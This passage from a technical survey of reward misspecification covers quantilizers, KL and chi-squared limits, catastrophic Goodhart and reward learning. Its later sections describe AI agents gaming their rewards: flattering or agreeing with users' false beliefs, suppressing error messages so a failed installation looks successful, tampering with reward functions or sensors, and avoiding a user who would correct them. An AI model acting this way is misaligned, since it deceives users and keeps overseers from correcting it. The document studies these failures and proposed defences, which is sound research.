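The agent's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. If the hidden cost averages 0.2 points under the starting policy (k = 0.2), a quantilizer with q = 0.01 loses at most 20 points to it on average. The guarantee shows an improvement only when the proxy gain is larger than this bound on the loss.

Taylor also proved that this guarantee is the best available if the designer knows only k. Suppose 1/q is the largest factor by which another strategy raises any action's probability, and a is the action it raises by that factor. In the worst case, the whole hidden cost falls on a, at k/start(a) each time the agent takes it. The average cost is then k under the starting policy and k/q under the other strategy, which matches the quantilizer's bound. The quantilizer also earns at least as much proxy reward as any strategy with the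 same largest factor, because it raises the probabilities of the actions with the highest proxy reward to the limit first. A strategy that uses an action the starting policy never takes has no guarantee, since that action's cost could be any size without affecting k.

Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of cap, because an output's chance of appearing among n draws is at most n times its original probability. Picking the best of 100 drafts therefore makes a bad draft at most 100 times as likely as before.

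#### What the bound takes for granted

The bound assumes that the starting policy's average hidden cost is small. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why this might be reasonable when the starting policy comes from human demonstrations. Teachers may forget to mention some failures in their reward function, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

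A language model trained on internet text is a less reassuring starting policy. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, points out that a model asked to continue a good person's plan might instead continue the plan of someone who only believes they are good, or imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable human. If the starting policy produces something harmful once in 200 outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do so half the time. Lowering q makes the agent more capable but weakens the bound proportionally, and the post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the model it starts from. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the starting distribution. The reply is fair, but it means that a designer mainly has to establish the quality of the starting distribution.

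The cap also applies to each action separately, and the designer decides what counts as one action. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive choices with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence 10²⁰ times more likely, so the guarantee is useful only if "action" means the whole plan. Carey therefore treats each complete policy as one action when applying the theory to tasks with many steps.

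The guarantee also requires that the proxy never understates the true reward, or does so only by a limited amount. Suppose the starting policy chooses equally often between two actions, one with a hidden benefit of a million points and the other with a hidden cost of a million, so the average hidden cost is zero. If the second action has the higher proxy score, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it and loses a million points. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only copying the starting policy has any guarantee. When only the costs are limited, the best guarantee comes from copying or from maximising the proxy outright, never from a quantilizer in between.

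Carey's three experiments used tasks for which both the proxy and the true reward were known. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a simulated hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball video game, the proxy was the score, while the true reward also penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the proxy did badly on the true reward in all three tasks. Quantilizers did better than these agents, but they did somewhat worse than imitation of the human players in the car and pinball tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, the only task where this happened.

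Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's condition on hidden benefits, so the tasks where the method succeeded were not the same as those the guarantee covered. The theorem describes an agent that samples exactly from the top of a known distribution, whereas Carey's networks had to learn from recorded games. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

### How much a KL limit permits

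A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between new and starting probabilities. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, and even an enormous ratio has a modest logarithm. Suppose that the starting policy causes some disaster with probability one in a billion, and that a new policy causes it with probability 0.1 and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

0.1 · ln(0.1/10⁻⁹) + 0.9 · ln 0.9 = 1.84 − 0.09 = 1.75 nats

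A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can move up to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the starting policy, which is more than twice the 1.75 nats that the other policy moved. Yet it can't raise the probability of the disaster above one in ten million. If the disaster loses a billion points, the expected loss is 1 point under the starting policy, at most 100 under the quantilizer, and 100 million under the policy that moved 1.75 nats.

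The chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly to large ratios, because it averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(new ‖ start) = Σ new(y) · ( new(y)/start(y) ) − 1

Raising the disaster's probability to 0.1 gives a chi-squared divergence of about ten million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never exceeds 99. The three measures can be compared by setting each limit at the largest value this quantilizer can reach and finding the highest probability of disaster that the limit allows:

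| Limit on the change | Highest probability of the one-in-a-billion event |
|---|---|
| No output more than 100 times likelier | 0.00001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 0.03% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 25% |

A defender of KL penalties can answer that the table shows the worst a limit permits, which an optimal policy need not do. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting multiplies an output's probability by at most e^(1/β), a cap like a quantilizer's. That factor is 4 at β = 0.721 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. To raise the disaster's probability from one in a billion to 0.1, its proxy reward would have to exceed that of all other outputs by about 18.5β. The danger therefore depends on whether the reward model ever makes errors that large, and on whether training reaches the tilted policy.

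### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the protection from a KL penalty depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0.

Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their share to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average, and the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.15 nats. Rewards above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs. Raising their share to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. By favoring ever rarer outputs, a policy can reach any average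 proxy reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, which is light-tailed, adding 10 points in this way would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

The general theorem uses the same construction. It matters for safety because a light-tailed true reward can't rise much when the divergence is near zero. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy reward and almost no divergence, but no more true reward than the starting policy. The researchers call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

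They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as β falls to zero. The form of the tilt makes this plausible. Write T for the true reward and E for the error. The factor e^((T+E)/β) splits into e^(T/β) times e^(E/β), so with independence the true reward has the same distribution as if the designer had tilted by the true reward alone, and the error only adds to the divergence.

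The doubtful premise here is that the proxy's error is independent of the true reward, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. They give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, yet selecting for it can still fail. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has large errors only for outputs within one point of the average. Almost all of the very highest proxy scores then belong to these outputs, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise the true reward more than a point above average, even though the errors are light-tailed.

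The unfavourable theorem assumes a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues looked for one in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and had the larger model score another 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result from the larger model on random strings. The researchers then searched for strings that the larger model would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but the chat model was very unlikely to produce it. Using it in 1% of replies would therefore add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.019 points. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, the opposite of what a heavy tail would give, though the search covered only a minute part of the possible strings.

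A bounded reward also rules out the failure, and a designer can impose one by clipping extreme scores. But clipping does harm when those scores reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues mention an agent that trades shares, where profits are known to be heavy-tailed. If its reward ignores the size of very large gains and losses, the agent has no incentive to avoid ruin.

Their theorem also shows only that the bad policies exist. With a fixed penalty coefficient β, they expect training in most cases to increase both reward and divergence rather than settle on a policy with almost no divergence. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence, because an agent at the cap can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. They suspect that error and quality are linked, because over-optimising reward models has caused measured losses even though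 the scores are light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose proxies that correlate with good results in the behaviour they have seen, and *Correlated Proxies* builds its guarantee on this observation. It requires the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that occur under the starting policy. Reward hacking then means that maximising the proxy yields less true reward than the starting policy earned. In one example, autonomous cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic, but cars trained on speed alone block a slip road, so motorway traffic flows fast while the drivers behind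 them wait indefinitely.

Measure each gain over the starting policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The theorem is then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action there. The proof splits the proxy, in these units, into r times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of size χ² can raise its average by at most √χ² times that. Whatever proxy gain is left over must come from the true reward.

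With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a χ² of 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. With a χ² of 4, the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the bound is negative. For the one-in-a-billion disaster, χ² is ten million, so the bound is positive only if the proxy gain exceeds about 1,900 standard deviations. Since the proxy gain can't exceed √χ², a correlation of 0.3 gives a positive bound only for policies that achieve more than 95% of the largest proxy gain possible for their χ².

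The theorem differs from the usual KL penalty in what it compares as well as in how it measures the difference. The KL penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of actions, one situation at a time, while the theorem compares the situations that the two policies reach. When actions have lasting consequences, small differences in action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward penalises the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the starting policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. The theorem's comparison detects this change. For a chat assistant that answers a single message, the two comparisons are equivalent, because the answer has no further consequences in the model of the task. *Correlated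 Proxies* warns that they will no longer be equivalent as assistants hold longer conversations and use tools.

The researchers tested these penalties in five environments. They trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' situations and actions, which gave them an estimate of the ratio that the penalty needs. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, as the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength:

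| Environment | Starting policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin pump (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
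| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty was harmful in every task. For the insulin pump, a KL penalty on actions prevented disaster but didn't improve on the starting policy. A KL penalty on both situations and actions reached −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared, so most of the gain came from including situations in the comparison. The choice of divergence mattered more in the grid, where the same KL penalty reached only 6.86. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on situations alone gave the best result, −10.24. For the chat assistant, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 points, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. That test also used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

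These results use the penalty strength that worked best on the true reward, which a real designer doesn't know. The paper acknowledges this and reports that chi-squared penalties and penalties on situations also worked over a wider range of strengths. The theorem has the same difficulty, since choosing the right penalty requires knowing r, and measuring r requires some access to the true reward. To estimate r, a designer could have people carefully score a sample of the starting policy's behaviour. But if those people make the same mistakes as the proxy, the estimate will be too high and the penalty too weak.

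### When the starting policy is an imitation

The bounds so far measure distance from the starting policy, but the designer often trusts something else, such as the people whose writing that policy learned to predict. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people being imitated.

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose trusted engineers never delete a company's backups, but a network trained to imitate them does so 0.5% of the time because training didn't fully rule the action out. The engineers' divergence from the network is only 0.005 nats, which is excellent imitation by the usual measure. A new policy that deletes the backups half the time is 1.96 nats from the network, but its divergence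 from the engineers is infinite because they never delete them. Training an imitator makes the divergence of the people it imitates from the network small, but a safety argument requires the divergence of the new policy from those people to be small.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that this problem is worse in unfamiliar situations. The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit needed to write it as a program. Any hypothesis about how the engineers behave can be altered by adding a clause under which they start maximising the proxy reward once some event occurs. If the event has never occurred, the altered hypothesis has predicted all past behaviour exactly as well as the original, so its weight relative to the original still depends only on the length of the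 added clause. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises the proxy therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor no larger than that length. If the clause took 20 bits, a KL limit of 14 nats would permit the switch.

Collecting more data barely helps. Fewer events remain unprecedented, but the researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

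The researchers tested part of this argument on a real network, the open language model Mixtral. Mixtral continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they trained a policy to write the teacher's lines, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Each conversation had at most 256 tokens (words or word fragments), and they fixed a budget for the policy's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation.

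With a budget of 20 nats, the trained teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty exchange counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and shorter turns leave room for more rewards. The policy used most of its budget at the start of the conversation. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to continued silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the policy did the same thing less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat version 89% of the time and over the 10-nat version 85% of the time.

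e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people being imitated. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained empty replies at least as often, although the average divergence per token was lower. The researchers advise developers to watch each episode's total divergence instead of the average per token.

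Cohen and colleagues keep KL divergence as the measure of closeness but change the starting policy. They show that total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved without regard to ratios, fails even when the starting policy is perfectly trustworthy, because under a limit on that distance only actions that maximise the proxy gain probability. Their new starting policy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent must stop and ask a person for help. If the true model is in the set, a policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is never smaller than its divergence from the people, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Nobody has a practical way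 to build this imitator for a large network.

One objection to the main theorem is that it assumes an ideal predictor that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, which a real network doesn't do. The experiment shows that a simple habit can take over a conversation with little divergence from the starting network, but it doesn't show that an agent can plan around an unprecedented event. A designer could also trust the starting network based on its own record, without having to trust the people behind it. But testing can't justify a very small q. After a million trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about three in a million at 95% confidence, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to three in ten thousand.

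### One reward for users who disagree

A reward fitted to many people's judgements can be wrong even if every judgement is honest, because a single reward may not be able to represent them all. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user compares outputs by a Bradley–Terry rule, so the chance that a user prefers one output to another rises smoothly with how much more useful it is to them. A parameter s (β in their paper) sets how sharply choices depend on usefulness. When s is large, users almost always choose the more useful output. Standard training fits one reward to everyone's comparisons, then maximises it within a KL limit.

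They prove that the resulting loss can grow exponentially in s. A numerical version of their example has three outputs, X, Y and Z, with s = 10 and usefulness measured from 0 to 1. For 9,998 of every 10,000 users, Z has a usefulness of 1, X of 0.1 and Y of 0. For the other two users, Y has a usefulness of 1, and X and Z have 0. On average, X is about 500 times as useful as Y.

Suppose the comparison data contain Z a hundred thousand times as often as X or Y. The fitted rewards of X and Y then depend almost entirely on how often each beats Z. X beats Z in about 2.2 of every 10,000 comparisons. Y beats Z in about 2.5, because the two unusual users choose Y over Z almost every time. Y therefore gets the higher reward, even though X would win 73% of direct comparisons with Y.

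This mistake wouldn't matter if the policy were free to choose anything, since Z has the highest reward and is also the most useful, but requiring the policy to stay close to the starting policy can make the mistake serious. Suppose the starting policy almost never produces Z and splits its outputs evenly between X and Y. A limit of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, keeps Z out of reach but lets the policy move everything to Y. Training does so, and average usefulness falls to about 0.0002, when a policy within the same limit could have achieved about 0.1.

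Instead of fitting a reward, Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy that does best in direct comparisons against the toughest rival within the same KL limit. Here it would favour X. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy and data, the best achievable usefulness is at most about s/2 times what this method delivers, or about 5 times when s = 10. They also prove that no method can guarantee a smaller factor when each user gives one comparison.

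The example depends on comparison data that are mostly about an output the starting policy hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison data and the starting policy have the same distribution of outputs. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), concluded that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and isn't inherent in fitting a single reward. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The later paper analyses training with a clipped reward. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the worst loss grows roughly as s times B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions are the same, the loss grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

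Developers can nearly meet this condition by having users compare outputs from the starting policy. They depart from it when they reuse comparisons of another model's outputs or keep old comparisons after adopting a new starting policy. Both papers also measure success by average usefulness, which assumes that one user's gain can be compared with another's. Someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to call X 500 times better than Y, but could still object to a method that picks Y when nearly three in four comparisons favour X.

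## Theory: deviations that work by manipulating the evaluator

A reward can be wrong independently of the agent, as when a rule counts invented sources as citations. When people supply the reward, the agent can also cause the error, because its outputs affect what those people believe and want. Limiting distortion gives little protection if the starting policy already produces outputs that cause such errors.

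### Flattery at a low cost in distortion

Suppose an assistant comments on essays, and 20% of its comments under the starting policy flatter the writer. The rater gives a flattering comment one point more than an equally useful plain one. With β = 0.5, tilting multiplies the weight of each flattering comment by e², or 7.39, and the share of flattery becomes

0.2 · 7.39 / (0.2 · 7.39 + 0.8) = 0.65

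The distortion is 0.47 nats. A quantilizer does no better here. With q = 0.3 and comments that differ only in flattery, it flatters 67% of the time.

Flattery incurs only a small KL penalty because the starting policy already produces it. If only one comment in a million had flattered, the same bonus would have raised the rate to about seven in a million. A KL penalty therefore restrains manipulation that is new to the policy much better than manipulation it learned from its training data.

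Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general formula for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of agreeing replies under the starting policy. Let m₁ be the starting policy's average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies, and m₀ the same average over correcting replies. Tilting changes the share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

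The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost always corrects the user, so such a model changes little. Whether agreement rises or falls depends on averages of exponentials, which rare high scores can dominate. Suppose corrections always score 1, while agreeing replies score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 5. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing replies average 0.05. At β = 5, agreement falls from 20% to 17%, but at β = 0.5 it rises to 88%, and nearly all of the agreeing replies are ones that score 5.

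When Shapira and colleagues scored replies with public reward models, replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions that contained a user's mistake. They suggest that human raters might teach a reward model this preference because the raters find agreement supportive or because they share the mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer.

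### What makes a deviation manipulative

A manipulative deviation earns reward by changing what the evaluator believes, prefers or records, rather than by doing the task better. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The definition used here relies on incentives. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, whether or not the agent planned its effect on the rater, so a designer can study the incentive without determining intent. The definition doesn't require covertness either, because people can be manipulated even when they see what is happening. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of guilt trips.

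A rough test for manipulation is whether the deviation would still have earned its extra reward if the agent had not influenced the evaluator's beliefs, preferences or records. But some influence is legitimate. An honest report of success also changes beliefs, and a tutor's task is to change them, so someone has to decide which changes are part of the task.

An agent can earn reward by changing its evaluator's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob initially rates this content at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each later step, so converting him increases its total reward if it plans three or more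 steps ahead. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have an objective of this form, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Planning over fewer steps removes some of these incentives, and developers have tested training that rewards one step at a time. But Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait is rewarded within a single step, while the resulting loss of user trust appears only over a longer horizon.

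### Hiding the residual

An agent can also make the specification appear to be met without changing the evaluator's preferences. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study people who compare an agent's runs without seeing everything that happened. In their main example, an assistant installs software by typing commands, and the user reads only a log. The assistant can suppress a command's error messages by adding a few characters to it.

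An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose an installation succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 1 point, no attempt 0, a failure with visible errors −1, and a failure with hidden errors −2, because the user can't repair it. A user who finds no message in the log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. To this user, an empty log is worth 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4.

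| Assistant's choice | True average | Average as the user sees it | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.20 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Don't install | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |

The residual is the same 40% of failed installations in the first two rows, but in the second row none of them appear in the log. Reward training on this user's judgements favours hiding errors, as it would for any user who put the chance of a hidden failure below 50%.

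Lang and colleagues define a run's overestimate as the amount by which the human's estimate of its value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its runs have both a higher average overestimate and a higher average value as estimated by the human. The definition uses only these averages, so it doesn't require the agent to have beliefs or plans.

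Their reference is the truly optimal policy, the one that is best by the true reward. They prove that if the policy that looks best to the human is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best, then the first shows deceptive inflation, a fault called overjustification, or both. The proof assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. For a least-change problem, the starting policy is the more natural reference. Suppose it hides errors in 20% of installations and shows them in the rest. At β = 0.5, tilting by the user's judgements raises the share with hidden errors to 29%, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the starting policy. The average overestimate rises from 0.13 to 0.18, so the new policy also shows deceptive inflation relative to the starting policy, although the theorem doesn't cover this comparison.

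Overjustification means giving up true reward so that the human underestimates the agent less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss the next step. In their second example, a successful installation produces no message by default, so a suspicious user assumes that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want. Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace another fault with overjustification.

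A designer who knows what the evaluator believes after each observation can correct for those beliefs when fitting the reward. This correction produced the optimal policy in three of four small tests, while standard training failed in all four. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's comparisons reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. A fitted reward can therefore match every comparison and still favour suppression. Designers also rarely know an evaluator's beliefs this precisely.

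### Reward learning that the agent cannot influence

Several designs try to remove the incentive to manipulate instead of correcting its effects. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that learn their reward function while they act on it. In its example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. A banker's life earns 10 points under the banker's reward, and a doctor's life earns 1 point under the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother, even if asking her loses a point under both rewards, because the remaining 9 points are more than the 1 point from asking the father.

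In a causal diagram of this case, an arrow runs from the child's action to the answer, and another from the answer to the reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function instead depends only on the environment. Arrows then run from the environment to the reward function and to the answers, but none run from the action or the answers to the reward function. The answers are only evidence. If R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and μ is a possible environment, the condition is

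P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over environments. The child's process meets it if the parents always agree, because asking either one then reveals a fact that the child can't alter.

A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent can still manipulate some unriggable ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent now always wants its own side to lose, which is much easier to arrange.

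Riggable processes can also lead an agent to avoid its evaluator. In a small simulated world, an agent could ask its parents whether it should become a banker or a doctor. Both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that had asked neither treated the two answers as equally likely. The agent went straight for the banker's money without asking. It earned 4.9 points by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the reward its parents would have named.

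Armstrong and colleagues can use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what the message would otherwise have been.

The drawback is that designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues also say that a process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. A designer who wants to be able to correct the reward later therefore has to give up some of the protection against rigging.

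### Judging the future by the current reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse a design that lets the reward function change. An agent in a grid earns points for carrying objects to a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function gives points for rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by. Other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. An ordinary agent switches both rewards to positive and collects everything.

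In the diagram, today's action affects tomorrow's reward by two paths, one through tomorrow's state of the world and one through tomorrow's reward function. Current-reward-function optimisation, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, removes the second path. An agent choosing at time k maximises Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. It therefore scores every future state by the reward function it has when it chooses.

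A third path can remain, because the agent's future reward function also determines its future actions. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its present function, so that its later actions serve its present aims. In the grid, it leaves the switches alone but avoids the user. An agent that plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions has no such reason, so it neither touches the switches nor avoids the user. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two to the designer. The first agent protects its reward function from accidents, while the second lets people change it.

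Even the second version assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world and that the reward depends only on the world's state. The first assumption fails if others can read the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that cares only about its present objective may also end up in a position where it can't achieve the next one.

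The design also doesn't repair errors already in the reward function. If the assistant's reward model has learned to give flattering comments an extra point, scoring the future by the current function preserves that point. Uninfluenceable learning could in principle correct for this by treating a high rating after flattery as weak evidence of usefulness. But Everitt and colleagues note that the designer would have to specify how ratings relate to the true reward, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn the relation from data.

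Protecting the reward function doesn't protect its inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. This is the same problem as hiding the residual. They propose calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the raw readings. This works only if the reward function can determine from those beliefs whether the agent has done the task.

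### Path-specific objectives

Some parts of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, are difficult to write a reward for. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part delicate if deliberate influence on it could also easily do harm. They propose giving the agent no reward for influencing delicate parts.

The diagram has one path from the action through ordinary variables to the reward and another through the protected variable. The objective counts only what travels along the first path. To calculate it, the designer picks a default action ā and predicts the course Z that the protected variable would take after it. The value of any other action a is then

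U(a, Z_ā)

which is the reward that a would earn if the protected variable still followed the course set by ā. In the essay example, suppose flattery earns its extra point by lifting the rater's mood. With the mood held at its level after a plain comment, flattering and plain comments earn the same, and tilting leaves flattery at 20% with no distortion.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10 points, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the objective treats the person as still standing there, pushing gains nothing, and the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. The objective stops the agent from moving the person to clear the path, but still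 lets it respond to where the person is.

The other two designs fit the same scheme. Scoring by the current reward function holds the protected variable, here the reward function, at its present value. Counterfactual reward learning uses the value this variable would have had under a default policy.

The method requires a causal model of the environment and some way to observe the protected variable, which is difficult when the variable is a state of mind. Experiments alone can't separate the two paths when effects unfold over several steps, but designers can calculate these effects in a simulation or estimate them with additional assumptions.

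### Choosing what to protect, and from what

Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of which variable to protect "a complicated ethical decision". In their simulated recommender system, they protected users' interests but not users' loyalty to the platform, because they thought a good service may fairly earn loyalty. A designer worried about compulsive use would protect loyalty too.

Beliefs are harder to protect than moods. A rater scores a comment based on their opinion of it, so protecting that whole opinion from influence would also remove the reward for being useful. The designer would have to separate the part of the opinion that depends on usefulness from the part that comes from flattery, and doing that reliably would solve most of the original problem.

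The default is just as open to dispute. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing, but a recommender system has to show something. Farquhar and colleagues used random recommendations as one default, but these also changed the simulated users' interests, because the users grew fonder of whatever they saw.

Using the person's initial preferences as the default also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If the chatbot keeps serving those preferences, it encourages habits that the user would otherwise have come to question. The right preferences can't be worked out from the mathematics either. Carroll and colleagues show that the equations that describe Bob's conversion also fit stories in which the influence seems welcome.

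Removing the incentive to influence someone also doesn't prevent influence as a side effect. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates each day at −10. The assistant isn't rewarded for changing his preferences; they change because of the life it steers him into. Serving the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant leads to the same result, because he would still have had the ambition.

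The recommender simulation shows the same effect. Path-specific training slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Accurate recommendations repeatedly show people what they already like, which in this simulation makes them like it more.

When influence was forbidden altogether, the only optimal policy in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples was to do nothing. They also tried allowing influence only when the person would judge the policy at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences that person could come to hold. In Bob's case, this too permits only inaction. Such caution would rule out much of what tutors and therapy chatbots are for. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

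### The case for the designs, and a penalty for side effects

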